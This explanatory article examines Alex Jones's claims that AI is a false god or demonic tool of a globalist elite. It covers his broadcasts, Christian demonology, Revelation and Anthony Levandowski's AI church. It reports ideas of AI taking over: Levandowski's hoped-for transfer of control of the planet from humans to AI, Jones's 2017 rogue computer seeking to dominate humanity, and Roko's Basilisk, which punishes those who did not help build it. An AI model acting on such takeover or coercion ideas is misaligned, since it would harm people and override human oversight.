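# Alex Jones on artificial intelligence as a false god or demonic force

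## Who is Alex Jones, and what part do demons play in his worldview?

Alex Jones (born 1974) is an American far-right broadcaster and conspiracy theorist who founded the website Infowars. He has spent about three decades claiming that a secret elite plans to enslave humanity. He now says artificial intelligence is part of that plan, describing it as a god that the elite is building and as part of a demonic attack on mankind. His remarks about AI draw mostly on a story, part political and part supernatural, that he was telling long before today's chatbots.

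Jones grew up near Dallas and then in Austin, Texas. As a teenager he read *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, in which Gary Allen, a writer from the anti-communist John Birch Society, argued that global bankers rather than elected officials controlled American politics. In April 1993, when Jones was finishing high school, a federal siege of a religious sect near Waco ended in a deadly fire. Around then he started a call-in show on Austin's public-access television, and in 1996 he moved to radio. His station fired him in 1999. Its manager said his views made advertising hard to sell, while Jones said the station had wanted him to stop attacking politicians. He founded Infowars the same year, and a national radio network picked up *The Alex Jones Show*.

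It is hard to establish how many people Jones reaches. By the company's own figures, Infowars had 10 million visitors a month and more than $50 million in annual revenue at its peak (Collins, 2026, *The Onion debuts new parody of Alex Jones' Infowars*). *The Endless Profitable Infowars* (Breddel, 2021), a master's thesis at Leiden University, gives similar traffic estimates from outside firms. Quantcast reported 10 million unique visitors in November 2016, and SimilarWeb reported 9.26 million visits in May 2020, nearly two years after Facebook, Apple, YouTube and Spotify had removed his material. The later figure probably represents a smaller audience, because one person can make many visits. Donald Trump gave Jones an interview in December 2015, while running for president.

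A gunman killed twenty first graders and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012. Jones told his audience that the massacre was a hoax, and victims' relatives sued him and won. After appeals he owed $1.25 billion in Connecticut and about $6 million in Texas, and the families had collected none of it by August 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Alex Jones' Texas court win* (2026).

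The judgments drove Jones into bankruptcy in 2022 and eventually led to him losing the Infowars platform, but he kept his audience and his business. The satirical newspaper The Onion has been trying to take over Infowars, and in July 2026 it launched a parody of the site under its own web address while it waited. Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* reports that by early September the Texas Supreme Court had left in place orders that stop a court-appointed receiver from seizing Infowars and leasing its intellectual property to The Onion. Jones, meanwhile, kept broadcasting on other sites and selling supplements and clothing. Alex Jones Live's press release *ALEX JONES RETURNS TO FORMER INFOWARS STUDIO* (2026) announced on 24 September that he was returning to the Austin studio from which he had run Infowars for more than fifteen years. Luciano's *Alex Jones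 Argues With AI, Which Promptly Hangs Up on Him* (2026) recounts that he was still on air on 3 December, when he quarrelled with an AI avatar and told it that it was "nothing but a program".

### The elite and its plan

Jones's villains are "the globalists", a supposed secret elite of bankers, officials and technologists who plan to rule humanity and reduce its numbers. He says they are working towards a world government called the New World Order, a term many conspiracy theorists use. Infowars once described its mission as exposing the globalists' lies and "their ultimate goal of enslaving humanity", on a since-deleted page quoted by Breddel.

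Jones's worldview starts from the claim that visible politics is staged. In his 2010 film *Police State 4*, he portrayed seven American presidents, including Richard Nixon and Barack Obama, as puppets. He attributed real power to bodies such as the National Security Council, which advises the president, and the Bilderberg group, a private annual meeting of European and North American politicians, financiers and academics that began in 1954.

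*Endgame: Blueprint for Global Enslavement*, a 139-minute film that Jones wrote, directed and narrated in 2007, is about what the elite wants. He argues that an international network has directed world affairs for centuries and that its guiding idea is eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children. According to the summary on Netflix's *Endgame* page, he predicts that once the elite has secured its world order, it will exterminate 80 percent of the population and enslave the rest. The synopsis in Critic, Sir!'s *Endgame* entry gives the same figure and adds a motive, that the elite will use advanced technology to live forever. Both are catalogue copy and no substitute for the film's own argument, but the detail about immortality matters for what Jones later made of AI because it shows that technology was already part of the plot in 2007.

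Jones did not invent this story. The Los Angeles Times' *‘New World Order’ on Independent Film Channel*, a review of a documentary about people who believe it, describes a loose movement that distrusts both American parties and expects a "power elite" to enslave everyone it does not kill. The reviewer described Jones as the movement's most prominent voice.

Much of his evidence consists of public documents that he reads as confessions. Jones and others treat Agenda 21, a non-binding agreement on sustainable development that governments adopted at a United Nations summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, as a step towards world government. He also cites the work of Klaus Schwab, the economist who founded the World Economic Forum. Current Affairs' *Alex Jones Wrote a Book* (2022) describes how Jones fills many pages of his own book with extracts from Schwab's, presenting them as a blueprint for taking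 over the world. The reviewer found Schwab's originals merely boring, full of platitudes about new technologies changing society. The agreement, the meetings and the books are real and open to criticism, but none of them contains a plan to kill four fifths of mankind. World population has also grown from roughly 6.7 billion in 2007 to more than 8 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a depopulation scheme, although a believer can reply that the killing has not started yet.

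### The force behind the elite

Everyone in this political story is human, but in a 2016 broadcast Jones put something nonhuman above them. The Week's *Alex Jones shares some interesting thoughts on Donald Trump, aliens, and Satan* gives the passage at length. The order of his statements matters because a listener who knows his later talk about AI could easily misread the passage.

Jones said Americans were being manipulated by an "algorithm of tyranny" so sophisticated that it could predict the future, and that only a few thousand people were in on the whole scheme. He described the globalists as an elite "playing God" and building a world in which "normal human life is over". "It's the devil, okay?" he said of what he thought was driving them, adding, "It is an alien force, not of this world, attacking humanity". He admitted that he did not know exactly what it was or what it was doing,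 but he was sure that "this is not human intelligence".

Jones was warning about the force behind the globalists, though the passage can sound like a warning about computers because "algorithm" and "not human intelligence" appear so close together. In his account, the algorithm was the globalists' technique for managing people, and the inhuman intelligence was attacking humanity. He said that the Bible "and every other ancient text" described this intelligence, which rules out a twenty-first-century machine. He offered no evidence beyond those texts and his own unspecified research. He also remarked that even ten years earlier "it wasn't like this". That would have been about the time of *Endgame*, but it is unclear whether he meant that the world had changed or that his view of it had.

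In Christian teaching, the devil, or Satan, is the chief of the evil spirits, and demons are the lesser ones. Christians have traditionally taken them to be angels who rebelled against God. They tempt and deceive people, and in the Gospels they also enter people and speak through them. In October 2016 Jones, citing unnamed sources, told his audience that the presidential candidate Hillary Clinton was "an abject, psychopathic demon from Hell" who would try to destroy the planet as soon as she took power. She lost the election, so the prediction went untested. Lange, in *Alex Jones claims sources have told him Hillary Clinton is an actual demon*, took him to mean it literally. His appeal to sources supports that reading, since an insult would not need one, though a listener might take the phrase as mere abuse, as Trump had called her "the Devil" at a debate. If Jones did mean it literally,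 he was drawing little distinction between the human elite and the demonic power above it.

Many Christians, especially evangelicals and Pentecostals, believe that demons are at war with God's people, who fight back with prayer and faith. They call this spiritual warfare, and usually cite a line in the New Testament letter to the Ephesians that describes the real struggle as one against evil spirits rather than "flesh and blood". On this view, demons may be behind a bad government. Jones's politics fits this pattern. As Breddel puts it, he presented Trump's election in 2016 as a rare victory for his side in a war for the soul of humanity.

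### Aliens and demons before Jones

Jones calls the same enemy both Satan and an alien, a link other people had made decades before he went on air. The most familiar theory about unidentified flying objects (UFOs) is that they are craft from other planets. The rival interdimensional hypothesis holds that they come from other dimensions or planes of existence alongside our own, whose supposed inhabitants are called interdimensional beings. The American occultist Meade Layne proposed a version on 4 July 1947, in the first summer of "flying saucer" reports. He thought that the visitors meant well, and that their discs were "etheric" and could pass into and out of ordinary matter. The idea of an etheric plane came from Theosophy, a nineteenth-century occult movement.

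Later writers linked UFOs to demons. In *Passport to Magonia* (1969), the ufologist Jacques Vallée compared modern sightings with old folklore and argued that a parallel universe coexists with ours. John Keel went further in *UFOs: Operation Trojan Horse* (1970). He proposed that a single non-human intelligence had staged events throughout history, and that demons, fairies, ghosts, vampires and flying saucers were all disguises for it.

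In 1990, Vallée argued against the idea that close encounters were visits from space. He said that there were far too many reports for any survey of the planet, that the human-like bodies witnesses described were unlikely to have evolved elsewhere, and that such reports ran through all of recorded history. These are fair points against spaceships, but they are much weaker evidence for other dimensions. All three are equally what one would expect if there were no visitors and people in every age had explained odd experiences with beings from their own culture.

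For Keel, then, "demon" was an old label for something unknown. Some Christian writers argued the reverse, that the demons are real and the spacemen are their disguise. Seraphim Rose, an American Orthodox monk, made that argument in a chapter added to the 1979 expanded edition of *Orthodoxy and the Religion of the Future*, and the idea has also had a following among American evangelicals. Jones's 2016 broadcast has traces of both views. "It's the devil" is the Christian one, while his appeal to every ancient text, with the Bible as one among many, is closer to Keel's. A likely source is William Cooper, a radio host who influenced Jones and phoned in to his early shows. Cooper's book *Behold a Pale Horse* (1991), which takes its title from the Book of Revelation, had already combined claims about UFOs and a secret world government.

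### Idols, the beast and transhumanism

An idol, or false god, is a created thing to which people give the worship or trust that Christians believe they owe to God alone. The Ten Commandments forbid idolatry. The standard example is a statue, though preachers use the word just as readily for money or the state. An idol needs no power of its own. One psalm mocks idols for having mouths but being unable to speak, and the apostle Paul told the Christians of Corinth that an idol is nothing, though he wrote in the same letter that sacrifices to idols are really offerings to demons. Christians have kept both ideas, which lead to different claims about AI. A person who calls AI an idol is describing how people treat it, and could be right even if it is only software. The claim that a demon acts or speaks through AI is about what AI is, and needs a different kind of evidence.

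The Antichrist, in Christian end-times belief, is a deceiver who rules the world before Christ returns. In the New Testament, the word appears only in the letters of John. The full portrait combines those letters with other passages, above all chapter 13 of the Book of Revelation. In that chapter, a beast rises from the sea, and a dragon, which stands for Satan, gives it authority over every nation. A second beast persuades people to make an image of the first and gives the image breath so that it speaks. Anyone who refuses to worship the image must die. The second beast also forces everyone to take a mark on the right hand or forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it.

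Many biblical scholars read the chapter as an attack on the worship of Roman emperors in the author's day. Other Christians read it as a forecast, and have suspected that barcodes, payment cards or implanted chips were the mark. To them, artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate for the man-made image that talks. The chapter also resembles the plot of *Endgame*. Both describe a single world power that controls ordinary life and kills on a mass scale, so a listener who knows Revelation can easily hear Jones's political story as a religious one.

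Transhumanism is the secular idea that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in a 1957 essay and later served as president of Britain's Eugenics Society. He is a real link between transhumanism and eugenics, but his interest in both does not show that anyone plans to kill billions. Christian critics tend to object that transhumanists are trying to engineer the eternal life that only God can give.

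In the same 2016 broadcast in which he accused the elite of playing God, Jones demanded "the advanced life extension" for himself, along with space flight and "inter-dimensional travel". He said that God had promised these things and that he would not let Satan steal them.

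## In what ways does Jones call AI a god or a demon?

Jones has accused the globalists at least twice of making a god out of AI. He is much less direct about demons. In October 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that beings people meet on hallucinogenic drugs explain AI to the engineers who go on to build it. This is close to, but not quite, the conduit claim that demons or other non-human beings act or speak through AI systems. He also told Carlson that the Book of Revelation describes what is happening now, but he did not connect that to AI.

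### The computer of 2017

Jones told an earlier version of the story, without a god or a demon, on 6 September 2017, when he discussed AI on his show with Mike Cernovich, a right-wing commentator known for promoting Pizzagate, the false story that leading Democrats ran a paedophile ring. "The computer is already warring humans against each other," Jones said, according to Salon's *Alex Jones, Mike Cernovich warn of dangers of brain-eating robots*. He said it was doing this with stories about race and culture, and by bringing in "Islamicists" as an outside stimulus to "supercharge" the conflict.

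At one point Jones says of the Islamists that "it wants to take us over like the A.I." The sentence is hard to follow, but it makes Islam and AI sound like rival conquerors. Salon took him to mean that a rogue program was bringing Muslims into America and stirring up racial tension so that it could take control of humanity. That seems a fair reading, though Jones did not say which computer he meant or who had built it.

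Cernovich, not Jones, then predicted "little quantum A.I. bots" that could enter part of a person's brain unnoticed, with effects like those of the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*. Jones replied that soldiers had been living with something similar for about twenty years. He claimed that the military gave them an "anti-stress vaccine" that was really a nanotech virus and ate certain parts of the brain. There is no evidence that such a vaccine exists.

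The computer plays much the same role in this story as the devil did in Jones's 2016 broadcast, since both are inhuman intelligences attacking mankind. But the computer is a stock science fiction figure, a machine with its own aims, and Jones did not suggest that any spirit was directing it. The story also lacks the globalists, who in his later statements are the ones who want AI to take over.

### The god of the globalists

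In an interview on 16 May 2023 on *War Room*, the show of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Jones quoted Elon Musk as saying, "Beware of those that worship AI Gods," according to the transcript in Media Matters' *Alex Jones says Elon Musk “more and more is joining our team”*. In the same answer, Jones talked about life extension and said Musk was joining their side because he found the globalists' future so dystopian.

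Jones linked the warning to Klaus Schwab, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil is the best-known person predicting the singularity, a moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes life beyond recognition. Jones said that people with such ideas held closed meetings on life extension in big cities a couple of times a year, where they promoted transhumanism to the guests. He said they meant to race ahead with AI without worrying about the danger, because the wealthy would "basically live forever".

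He was surprisingly gentle about the guests, saying they were "not bad people" and that most of them went because they wanted to live forever. He named the actor William Shatner and the podcaster Joe Rogan among those who had gone. His account amounts to a charge of idolatry, since the guests, as he describes them, are looking to a machine for eternal life. Yet Jones had demanded life extension for himself in 2016.

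Musk does not appear to have said the words that Jones attributed to him. The most likely source is an interview that Musk gave Carlson in April 2023, a month before the *War Room* broadcast, in which Musk talked about the ambitions of Google's co-founder Larry Page. A speaker in Petersonsphere's *I Hope People Are Confused When They Say This*, a transcript of an online discussion, remembered Musk telling Carlson that the head of Google had said they were building a god. If Jones had this in mind, he turned an anecdote about what one developer hoped to make into a warning about people who worship it.

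Musk is also an odd recruit for a campaign against transhumanism. He has warned about AI, but Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that his answer to what he called its "existential threat" was that humans must merge with machines, which is a strongly transhumanist proposal.

Jones returned to AI gods in his long interview with Carlson, who left Fox News in 2023 and now has his own online show. They mention protests due that weekend, which dates the conversation to mid-October 2025. Cockatoo's *Alex Jones Warns of the Globalist Death Cult* is a machine-made transcript of it without speaker names. The way the men address each other usually makes clear who is talking, but the wording is approximate, with "the mark of the beast" transcribed as "Margaret the Beast", for example.

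About 24 minutes in, Jones attacked the Great Reset, the World Economic Forum's programme for rebuilding economies after the Covid-19 pandemic, which he regards as part of the globalists' plan. He said the globalists themselves write that "the future isn't human", that people and families are bad, and that "we're going to have these AI gods that take over". He called this "beyond supervillain stuff" and "real super demon stuff".

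In those last words, Jones is describing the globalists' plan, and "super demon" is the next step up from "supervillain", though out of context the words could be read as saying that AI is a demon. The gods are also part of the globalists' plan. Jones is telling Carlson what he thinks they want, and he does not grant that a machine could really be divine.

Jones did not say which writings promise AI gods. Later in the interview, he said that books by Harari and Kurzweil reveal a plan for a "scientific world dictatorship". Both have written about machines that surpass people. Kurzweil looks forward to them, but Harari has mostly treated them as a danger, so his work is weak evidence of such a plan. Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded around AI, would have been a better example of treating AI as a god, but Jones did not mention it to Carlson.

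### The beings behind the engineers

Before a break in the interview, Jones said he wanted to get to "some transhumanism AI stuff". He got his chance when Carlson asked whether people were talking about God more than they had ten years earlier. Jones answered by talking about DMT, a powerful hallucinogen found in the Amazonian brew ayahuasca.

Jones said he had never taken the drug, but that almost everyone who does meets creatures that look like court jesters or space aliens. He said the creatures all tell people that there are too many humans and that whoever wipes out the population will become a god. Carlson remarked that if "some demon" tells you to kill people so that you can become God, that must be bad. Jones agreed, and said that "tech heads" were fond of hallucinogens. As they get deeper into the drugs, he said, the creatures start explaining to them "the system they're going to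 build, the AI, the takeover, and this new species", and how people will transcend death.

This gives demons a part in making AI. Carlson introduced the word "demon", but Jones accepted it, and a minute or so later he spoke of people who "dial into demons and fallen angels". He seems to regard the jesters, the aliens and the demons of the Bible as the same beings, as he did with the devil and the alien force in 2016.

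He still stopped short of calling AI a conduit for these beings. In his account they speak to engineers, who then build a machine, but he does not say that they speak through the machine once it is running or that they live in it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know what a chatbot is, because a machine designed by demons would still be only a machine. A believer might reply that it would serve the demons' purposes either way.

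Jones went on to say that none of the globalists are atheists and that they are "into the occult". As an example, he said that members of Skull and Bones, a secret society at Yale University, lie in coffins for days trying to get spirits to enter them. He mentioned robots, computers and "wires in the brain" soon afterwards, in a muddled passage about seeing "past the veil" into other dimensions. But he credited the discovery to "hallucinogens and other things", and he never said that a spirit had entered a computer.

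All of this is hearsay. Jones said there had been studies of groups who shared these hallucinations, and that most of the tech people had talked about their experiences, but he named no study or engineer. The message he attributed to the creatures also closely resembles the plot of *Endgame*, his 2007 film. Jones would say they match because the globalists take their orders from demons, but it is at least as likely that he fitted other people's drug experiences to a story he had been telling for eighteen years.

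Carlson's remarks are easy to mistake for Jones's in a transcript without speaker names. Carlson, not Jones, called the internet demonic and said that many of the people developing AI are "really, really bad" because they think they are God.

Jones's three appearances on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world, probably brought his talk of elites and interdimensional beings to more people than his own show could. The first was in 2017 and the last, with the comedian Tim Dillon, was in 2020. The second, on 27 February 2019 with the martial artist Eddie Bravo, ran for nearly five hours, according to The Brogan Report's *Episode 1255*. Short clips from such long, rambling conversations are weak evidence that Jones believes demons inhabit AI.

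Jones had an obvious opportunity to say so in December 2026, when he quarreled on air with "Nora", an AI avatar that looks like a woman, as Luciano reported. Jones wanted to talk about Barbary pirates and "white slavery", and the avatar declined. *Alex Jones vs. AI fembot. Even the chatbot had enough* (Mark, 2026) reproduces the exchange that followed. Jones compared the avatar to the light an anglerfish dangles to lure small fish, and accused "an aggressive AI company" of feeding on lonely men. After the avatar hung up, he called it a fraud and a T-800, the killer robot from the *Terminator* films.

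He also posted on X about "Emma", another avatar from the same company, Nuance Labs. He complained that Emma denied being programmed, and said he had exposed its deception by asking whether it was claiming to be sentient. Jones took the denial as evidence of the company's dishonesty, though someone who thought that evil spirits talk through chatbots could easily have taken it as a sign of one. His insistence that Nora was "nothing but a program" even contradicts the conduit claim if he meant it strictly, but he may not have, since he said it during a quarrel that was also a show.

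### AI and the end times

Jones's fullest comments on the Antichrist also come from the Carlson interview. He brought up microchips and the mark of the beast while complaining about Christians who welcome such things as a sign that Jesus will return soon. A police officer had said something similar to him that day, and Jones thought the officer had misread Revelation.

Jones was criticizing belief in the rapture, the idea that Christ will take Christians up to heaven before the worst of the end times begins. He said that nobody had taught this until about 150 years ago, and he associated it with the Scofield Bible, an annotated edition that made the idea popular among American evangelicals. He pointed out that in Revelation the Antichrist makes war on the saints and overcomes them, so Christians who are being beheaded cannot already be in heaven. He used an American football metaphor, saying,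 "We lose in the third quarter, we win in the fourth quarter."

Jones then asked Carlson about the technology investor Peter Thiel, who had been giving lectures on the Antichrist. Jones defended Thiel for raising the subject and said everyone, including Trump, should be discussing Revelation because it describes what is happening now.

Jones does not mention AI in this passage, or earlier in the interview when he says that the globalists' "end game plan" includes a cashless society, a social credit score and "carbon lockdowns", in which the authorities would tell people when they may leave home. Listeners who know Revelation 13 may well think of the mark of the beast, and AI would be an obvious tool for running such a system, but Jones makes neither connection. In these statements he does not call AI the beast, its image or its mark, although it would be natural for him to link his belief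 that the end times have begun with his belief that the globalists want AI gods.

### How literally he means it

The Texas Tribune (2016) described monologues in which Jones seemed to sob with his face in his hands, then growled, then howled. In one show he called Hillary Clinton a witch and then "a whore of Babylon drunk on the blood of the saints", an image from Revelation. He stuck out his tongue, yowled and said, "So demonic." The article said it was as if he were "one-upping himself in real time", a description that could also fit his step from supervillain to super demon nine years later.

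Jones has also had a financial reason to frighten people. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *‘Absolutely Bonkers’* (2023) used text messages from his phone to show how Infowars spread fear and falsehoods while selling products to its audience, some at markups as high as 900 percent. A threat to the whole human race probably keeps customers listening better than a dull one. But the markups cannot show whether Jones believes what he says, since many people make money from things they believe.

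His talk with Carlson is better evidence, because in it he uses the same vocabulary in different ways within a few minutes. He said of his own lapses, "Sometimes like a devil jumps into me," which was plainly a figure of speech, as he explained that he meant he was busy or tired. He also said that he felt "the strongest demonic energy" in many big churches, and there he seems to have meant a real force. He was just as definite about God, who he said had often told him things that then came true.

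Most plausibly, Jones literally believes in demons and thinks they influence the globalists and some of the people who build AI. "AI gods" is his name for what those people want to make. "Super demon stuff" is probably an outburst of indignation at the plan rather than a considered view of what a computer is.

### What he wants done

Jones mostly proposes ordinary political action. Immediately after the "super demon" remark, he told people to recognise that they were under deliberate attack and to elect good legislators and governors. He praised Texas for suing BlackRock over its fossil fuel policies, and other states for withdrawing pension money from the firm.

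Jones was less sure about AI itself. He wanted a "major front and center discussion" about it. He said people ask him why he is for AI, and that he isn't, but "it's not going away". In his view, the globalists want a single central AI, while Musk wants many so that no one controls them all. Jones seemed drawn to Musk's approach, but then asked Carlson whether AI "just turns bad" whatever anyone does, and Carlson had no idea.

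Spreading AI among many owners is a sensible response to the fear that one group will use it to rule everyone else. It would not help if AI itself were demonic, because several demonic AIs would be no better than one. Jones's interest in the idea suggests that his main practical worry about AI is who will control it.

His spiritual advice to believers has little to do with machines, and he did not ask them to stop using AI. He recommended a personal relationship with God, in which people repent, ask to know the truth and then ask what mission God has for them. He said they would eventually start receiving "intel", though it might take days or years. He warned them not to "lay down and just trust in God", which fits his argument against the rapture: if Christians are going to be here for the Antichrist, they will have to fight.

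## What was the AI church Way of the Future, and how was it received?

Jones did not say who was promising "AI gods", but Anthony Levandowski, a well-known engineer, had made such a promise in legal papers ten years before the Carlson interview. Levandowski helped start Google's self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015, while he still worked there, he registered Way of the Future in California as a non-profit religious corporation.

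### The filings and the Wired reports

In the church's articles of incorporation, quoted in a commentary from the University of Chicago Divinity School, Levandowski said its purpose was to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". He said people would come to understand and worship this Godhead, and that this would improve society. "Godhead" is an old word for the divine nature, which Christians use mostly for the Trinity. He told the US Internal Revenue Service much the same, adding that the Godhead would be developed "through computer hardware and software".

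Hardly anyone noticed the church for two years. Levandowski left Google in 2016 and started a self-driving truck company, Otto, which Uber bought within eight months. Google's car business, Waymo, then alleged that he had taken trade secrets with him, and Uber fired him in May 2017. Wired uncovered the church's state filing that September, during the legal fight. Solon (2017), in *Deus ex machina*, followed up the story for the Guardian but got no reply from the church. She suggested that Levandowski must be glad of "this religious fall-back project".

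Most of what is known about the church's beliefs comes from an interview Levandowski gave Wired in November. He was to be the church's "Dean", with the power to appoint the board, and he was writing a scripture called "The Manual". Burke reports in *Former Google Exec Says Artificial Intelligence is 'God,' Creates New Religion* that a liturgy would follow, and probably a place of worship.

### What Levandowski meant by a god

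Levandowski told Wired, "What is going to be created will effectively be a god." He asked what else anyone would call something "a billion times smarter than the smartest human", though he did not mean a god who makes lightning or hurricanes. Such a system is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Levandowski's god would be built by engineers, unlike the Christian God, who made the world and depends on nothing in it. The Lutheran writer Gene Veith noted in Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) that the church's statement of faith explicitly rejected the supernatural.

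Levandowski said people run the planet because they are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules. If something much smarter comes along, he reasoned, it will be in charge instead. The church regarded this as inevitable, so the only open question was how the new ruler would treat everyone else. Levandowski wanted a "peaceful, serene transition of control of the planet from humans to whatever", and he wanted the new intelligence to know who had helped it.

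He thought people could still influence the outcome because they were bringing the machine up. He compared it to a gifted child and said, "We're in the process of raising a god." He hoped it would see people as its "beloved elders" and let them keep their rights. He also asked whether you would rather be a pet or livestock, and pointed out that people feed and groom their pets but have less patience with an animal that bites.

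The church's website was milder. It described control passing from "people to people + 'machines'", as quoted by Love's Last Call, a small Christian prophecy podcast. That sounds like sharing power rather than giving it up.

It is not obvious what worshipping an AI would achieve. Mark Harris, who interviewed Levandowski for Wired, remarked that the only way to influence a deity is through prayer and worship. But engineers who can decide how the machine will behave have no need to pray to it. If nobody can control it, Levandowski has to hope that it happens to care about loyalty, and there is little reason to expect it to be grateful to its early supporters.

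### Closure and revival

Way of the Future never functioned much like a church. Brean (2017) wrote in *All Hail The Godbot* in November 2017 that it had no worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. "No doctrine" seems slightly unfair, since the church had a statement of faith. Otherwise, little had changed by the time it closed. Graziosi (2021) reported in *Alexander Levandowski* that it had never had a building and did not appear to hold regular meetings or ceremonies.

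Its finances also suggest that it was inactive. Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Closes His Church of AI* quotes a TechCrunch report that the church had $175,172 in 2017 and exactly the same amount when it closed. A church that was collecting money or paying rent would be unlikely to end up with the same balance.

Levandowski began winding up the church in June 2020, and it legally dissolved at the end of that year. He gave all its money to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. He said he had been thinking of closing the church for a long time, and that the protests after George Floyd's death had prompted him to act. Meanwhile, a judge had sentenced him to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. The closure was not reported until February, which is why some accounts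 date it to 2021.

In November 2023, a year after the launch of ChatGPT, Levandowski announced on a Bloomberg programme that he was restarting the church under the same name. According to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he said that "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. The figure is Levandowski's own, and other outlets repeated it, sometimes indirectly, without adding evidence for it. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023), a bulletin hosted by Baylor University, took it from the financial blog ZeroHedge.

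Levandowski still talked about AI in terms believers use for God, as something that could "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and guide people. But he now described the church as a way for people to understand AI and have a say in the public debate about it, and Gizmodo found the message "a little less mystical". Little seems to have come of the revival.

### How conservatives and Christians reacted

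There is no known comment on the church from Jones or Infowars. Other conservative outlets treated it mainly as a joke. TheBlaze explained the plan in *Ex-Google exec on his artificial intelligence church* (2017), asked "Sorry, what?" and then quoted Levandowski without further comment. Bois made fun of people worshipping at the feet of a "super computer robot" in a very short Daily Wire item, *New Religion Seeks To Welcome The ‘AI Messiah’*. Neither outlet offered a religious argument against the church, perhaps because they thought their readers would not need one.

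Burke, writing for the Christian broadcaster CBN, was surprisingly neutral. She reported that when Wired asked Levandowski about blasphemy, he said he expected some people to be upset, and she added no comment of her own. The Aquila Report, a site for conservative Presbyterians and other Reformed Christians, republished the article in which Brean wondered whether the church was a prank, a scam, a tax dodge or a sincere hope. A scam or a tax dodge seems unlikely. Google had paid Levandowski about $127 million, so $175,172 was a trivial sum to shelter, and he eventually gave it away.

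Veith made the most serious objection, that making a god with your own hands is "the textbook definition of idolatry". He thought the supposedly sophisticated new religion was very primitive, a technological form of animism in which people make a god out of an object, become afraid of it and then try to placate it. He wrote that neither the old idols nor the new one can "love, be righteous, or save". He referred readers to Jeremiah 10 and to Isaiah 44, where a carpenter cuts down a tree, cooks his dinner over half of it and bows down to the other half.

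The prophets mock the carpenter's idol because it is only a block of wood. Their mockery does not quite fit Levandowski's god, because he expected a machine that would answer, and he told Wired that people would literally be able to talk to it. Veith's main point still holds, because a worshipped machine is an idol even if it is intelligent. The term "animism" fits more loosely, because the church rejected the supernatural.

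Veith did not mention demons, but the host of the podcast *Love's Last Call* came closer to doing so. After insisting that God alone is Lord over all, the host said that God is allowing "the enemy", a common Christian name for the devil, to have his day. This suggests that the devil benefits from the church, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a demon inhabits the AI.

Not every Christian who commented was hostile. Christopher Benek, a Florida pastor and the founding chair of the Christian Transhumanist Association, told Solon that AI was one more technology that people had created under God's guidance and could use for good or evil. He even thought it could "participate in Christ's redemptive purposes". He was defending AI rather than Levandowski's church, but he admitted that Christians did "a terrible job of reaching out to Silicon Valley types".

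By 2023 the novelty had worn off. CathNews, a Catholic news site in New Zealand, reported the church's revival without objection in *Former Google engineer’s AI church*, which it filed under "Odd Spot".

### Gods and demons in Silicon Valley

Levandowski was unusual in registering a church, but many people in technology talk about AI in religious terms. The most famous example is probably Elon Musk's remark at a 2014 conference that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." TechRadar was still quoting it in July 2026, as its quote of the day (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). Musk was warning about overconfident engineers and used the demon as a figure of speech for a machine they could not control, although the line on its own sounds like something Jones might say. He went on to talk about stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it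 "doesn't work out".

Musk has also described AI as a god. In his 2023 interview with Carlson, he said Larry Page wanted a "digital god". That November, when an interviewer asked him about copyright lawsuits against AI companies, he joked that a digital god would have arrived by the time the courts decided them. IBTimes UK's *To Optimus, We Are the Gods* (2026) reports that on the first episode of the podcast *God Coded*, released on 1 December 2026, he suggested that people may eventually worship AI, and also that humans are the gods of Optimus, the robot his company Tesla makes. In the same episode he saw a "good chance" that God had created humans in his image, according to Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026). Over twelve years, Musk has described intelligent machines as demons, gods and human creations, so it is hard to take any one of these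 as his doctrine.

People who otherwise disagree about AI also describe it in religious terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it a "magic intelligence in the sky". Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern AI and now warns against it, told the Associated Press that "it really is godlike" (*AI Apocalypse?*, AP News, 2025). Ray Kurzweil eventually said yes when asked whether AI was his religion. Others use the comparison as an insult. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said his rivals talked almost as if "they think they're creating God or something", and the physicist Max Tegmark condemned a "pseudoreligious pursuit to try to build an alternative God".

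*Cult of Anthropic Insiders Rumored to Be Worshipping Claude as a God* (Tangermann, 2026) repeated a rumour from a columnist at The Spectator that engineers at the AI company Anthropic worship its model, Claude. The columnist qualified the claim with "if true".

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology at Knox College, noticed this kind of language in the early 2000s and thought it resembled early Christianity. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses were meant to encourage people in hard times by promising a new world and a glorious new body to live in it. In Geraci's view, believers in the singularity keep the promise but replace God with a cosmic law of progress. He has two explanations for why talk that was "once very weird is kind of everywhere". One is that Altman now has a financial incentive to say that human-level AI is close. The other is that people are religious by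 nature, so those who have given up ordinary religion look for transcendence somewhere else.

Money may explain why the talk has spread, but it does little to explain Levandowski, who took no salary from his church and founded it years before the boom. Geraci's second explanation fits him better, though it is so general that it would be hard to disprove.

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes a similar argument in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. He argues that computing culture "recycles the tropes of traditional religions" because people developed those patterns to cope with their fears about death and the future. His best example is Roko's Basilisk, which he considers more influential than Levandowski's church. This thought experiment came from LessWrong, an internet forum made up almost entirely of atheists. It imagines a future superintelligence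 that wants to do as much good as possible, and so wants to exist as soon as possible. To speed up its creation, it will torture anyone who heard about it and did not help to build it. Epstein says this is hell, with a duty to convert unbelievers.

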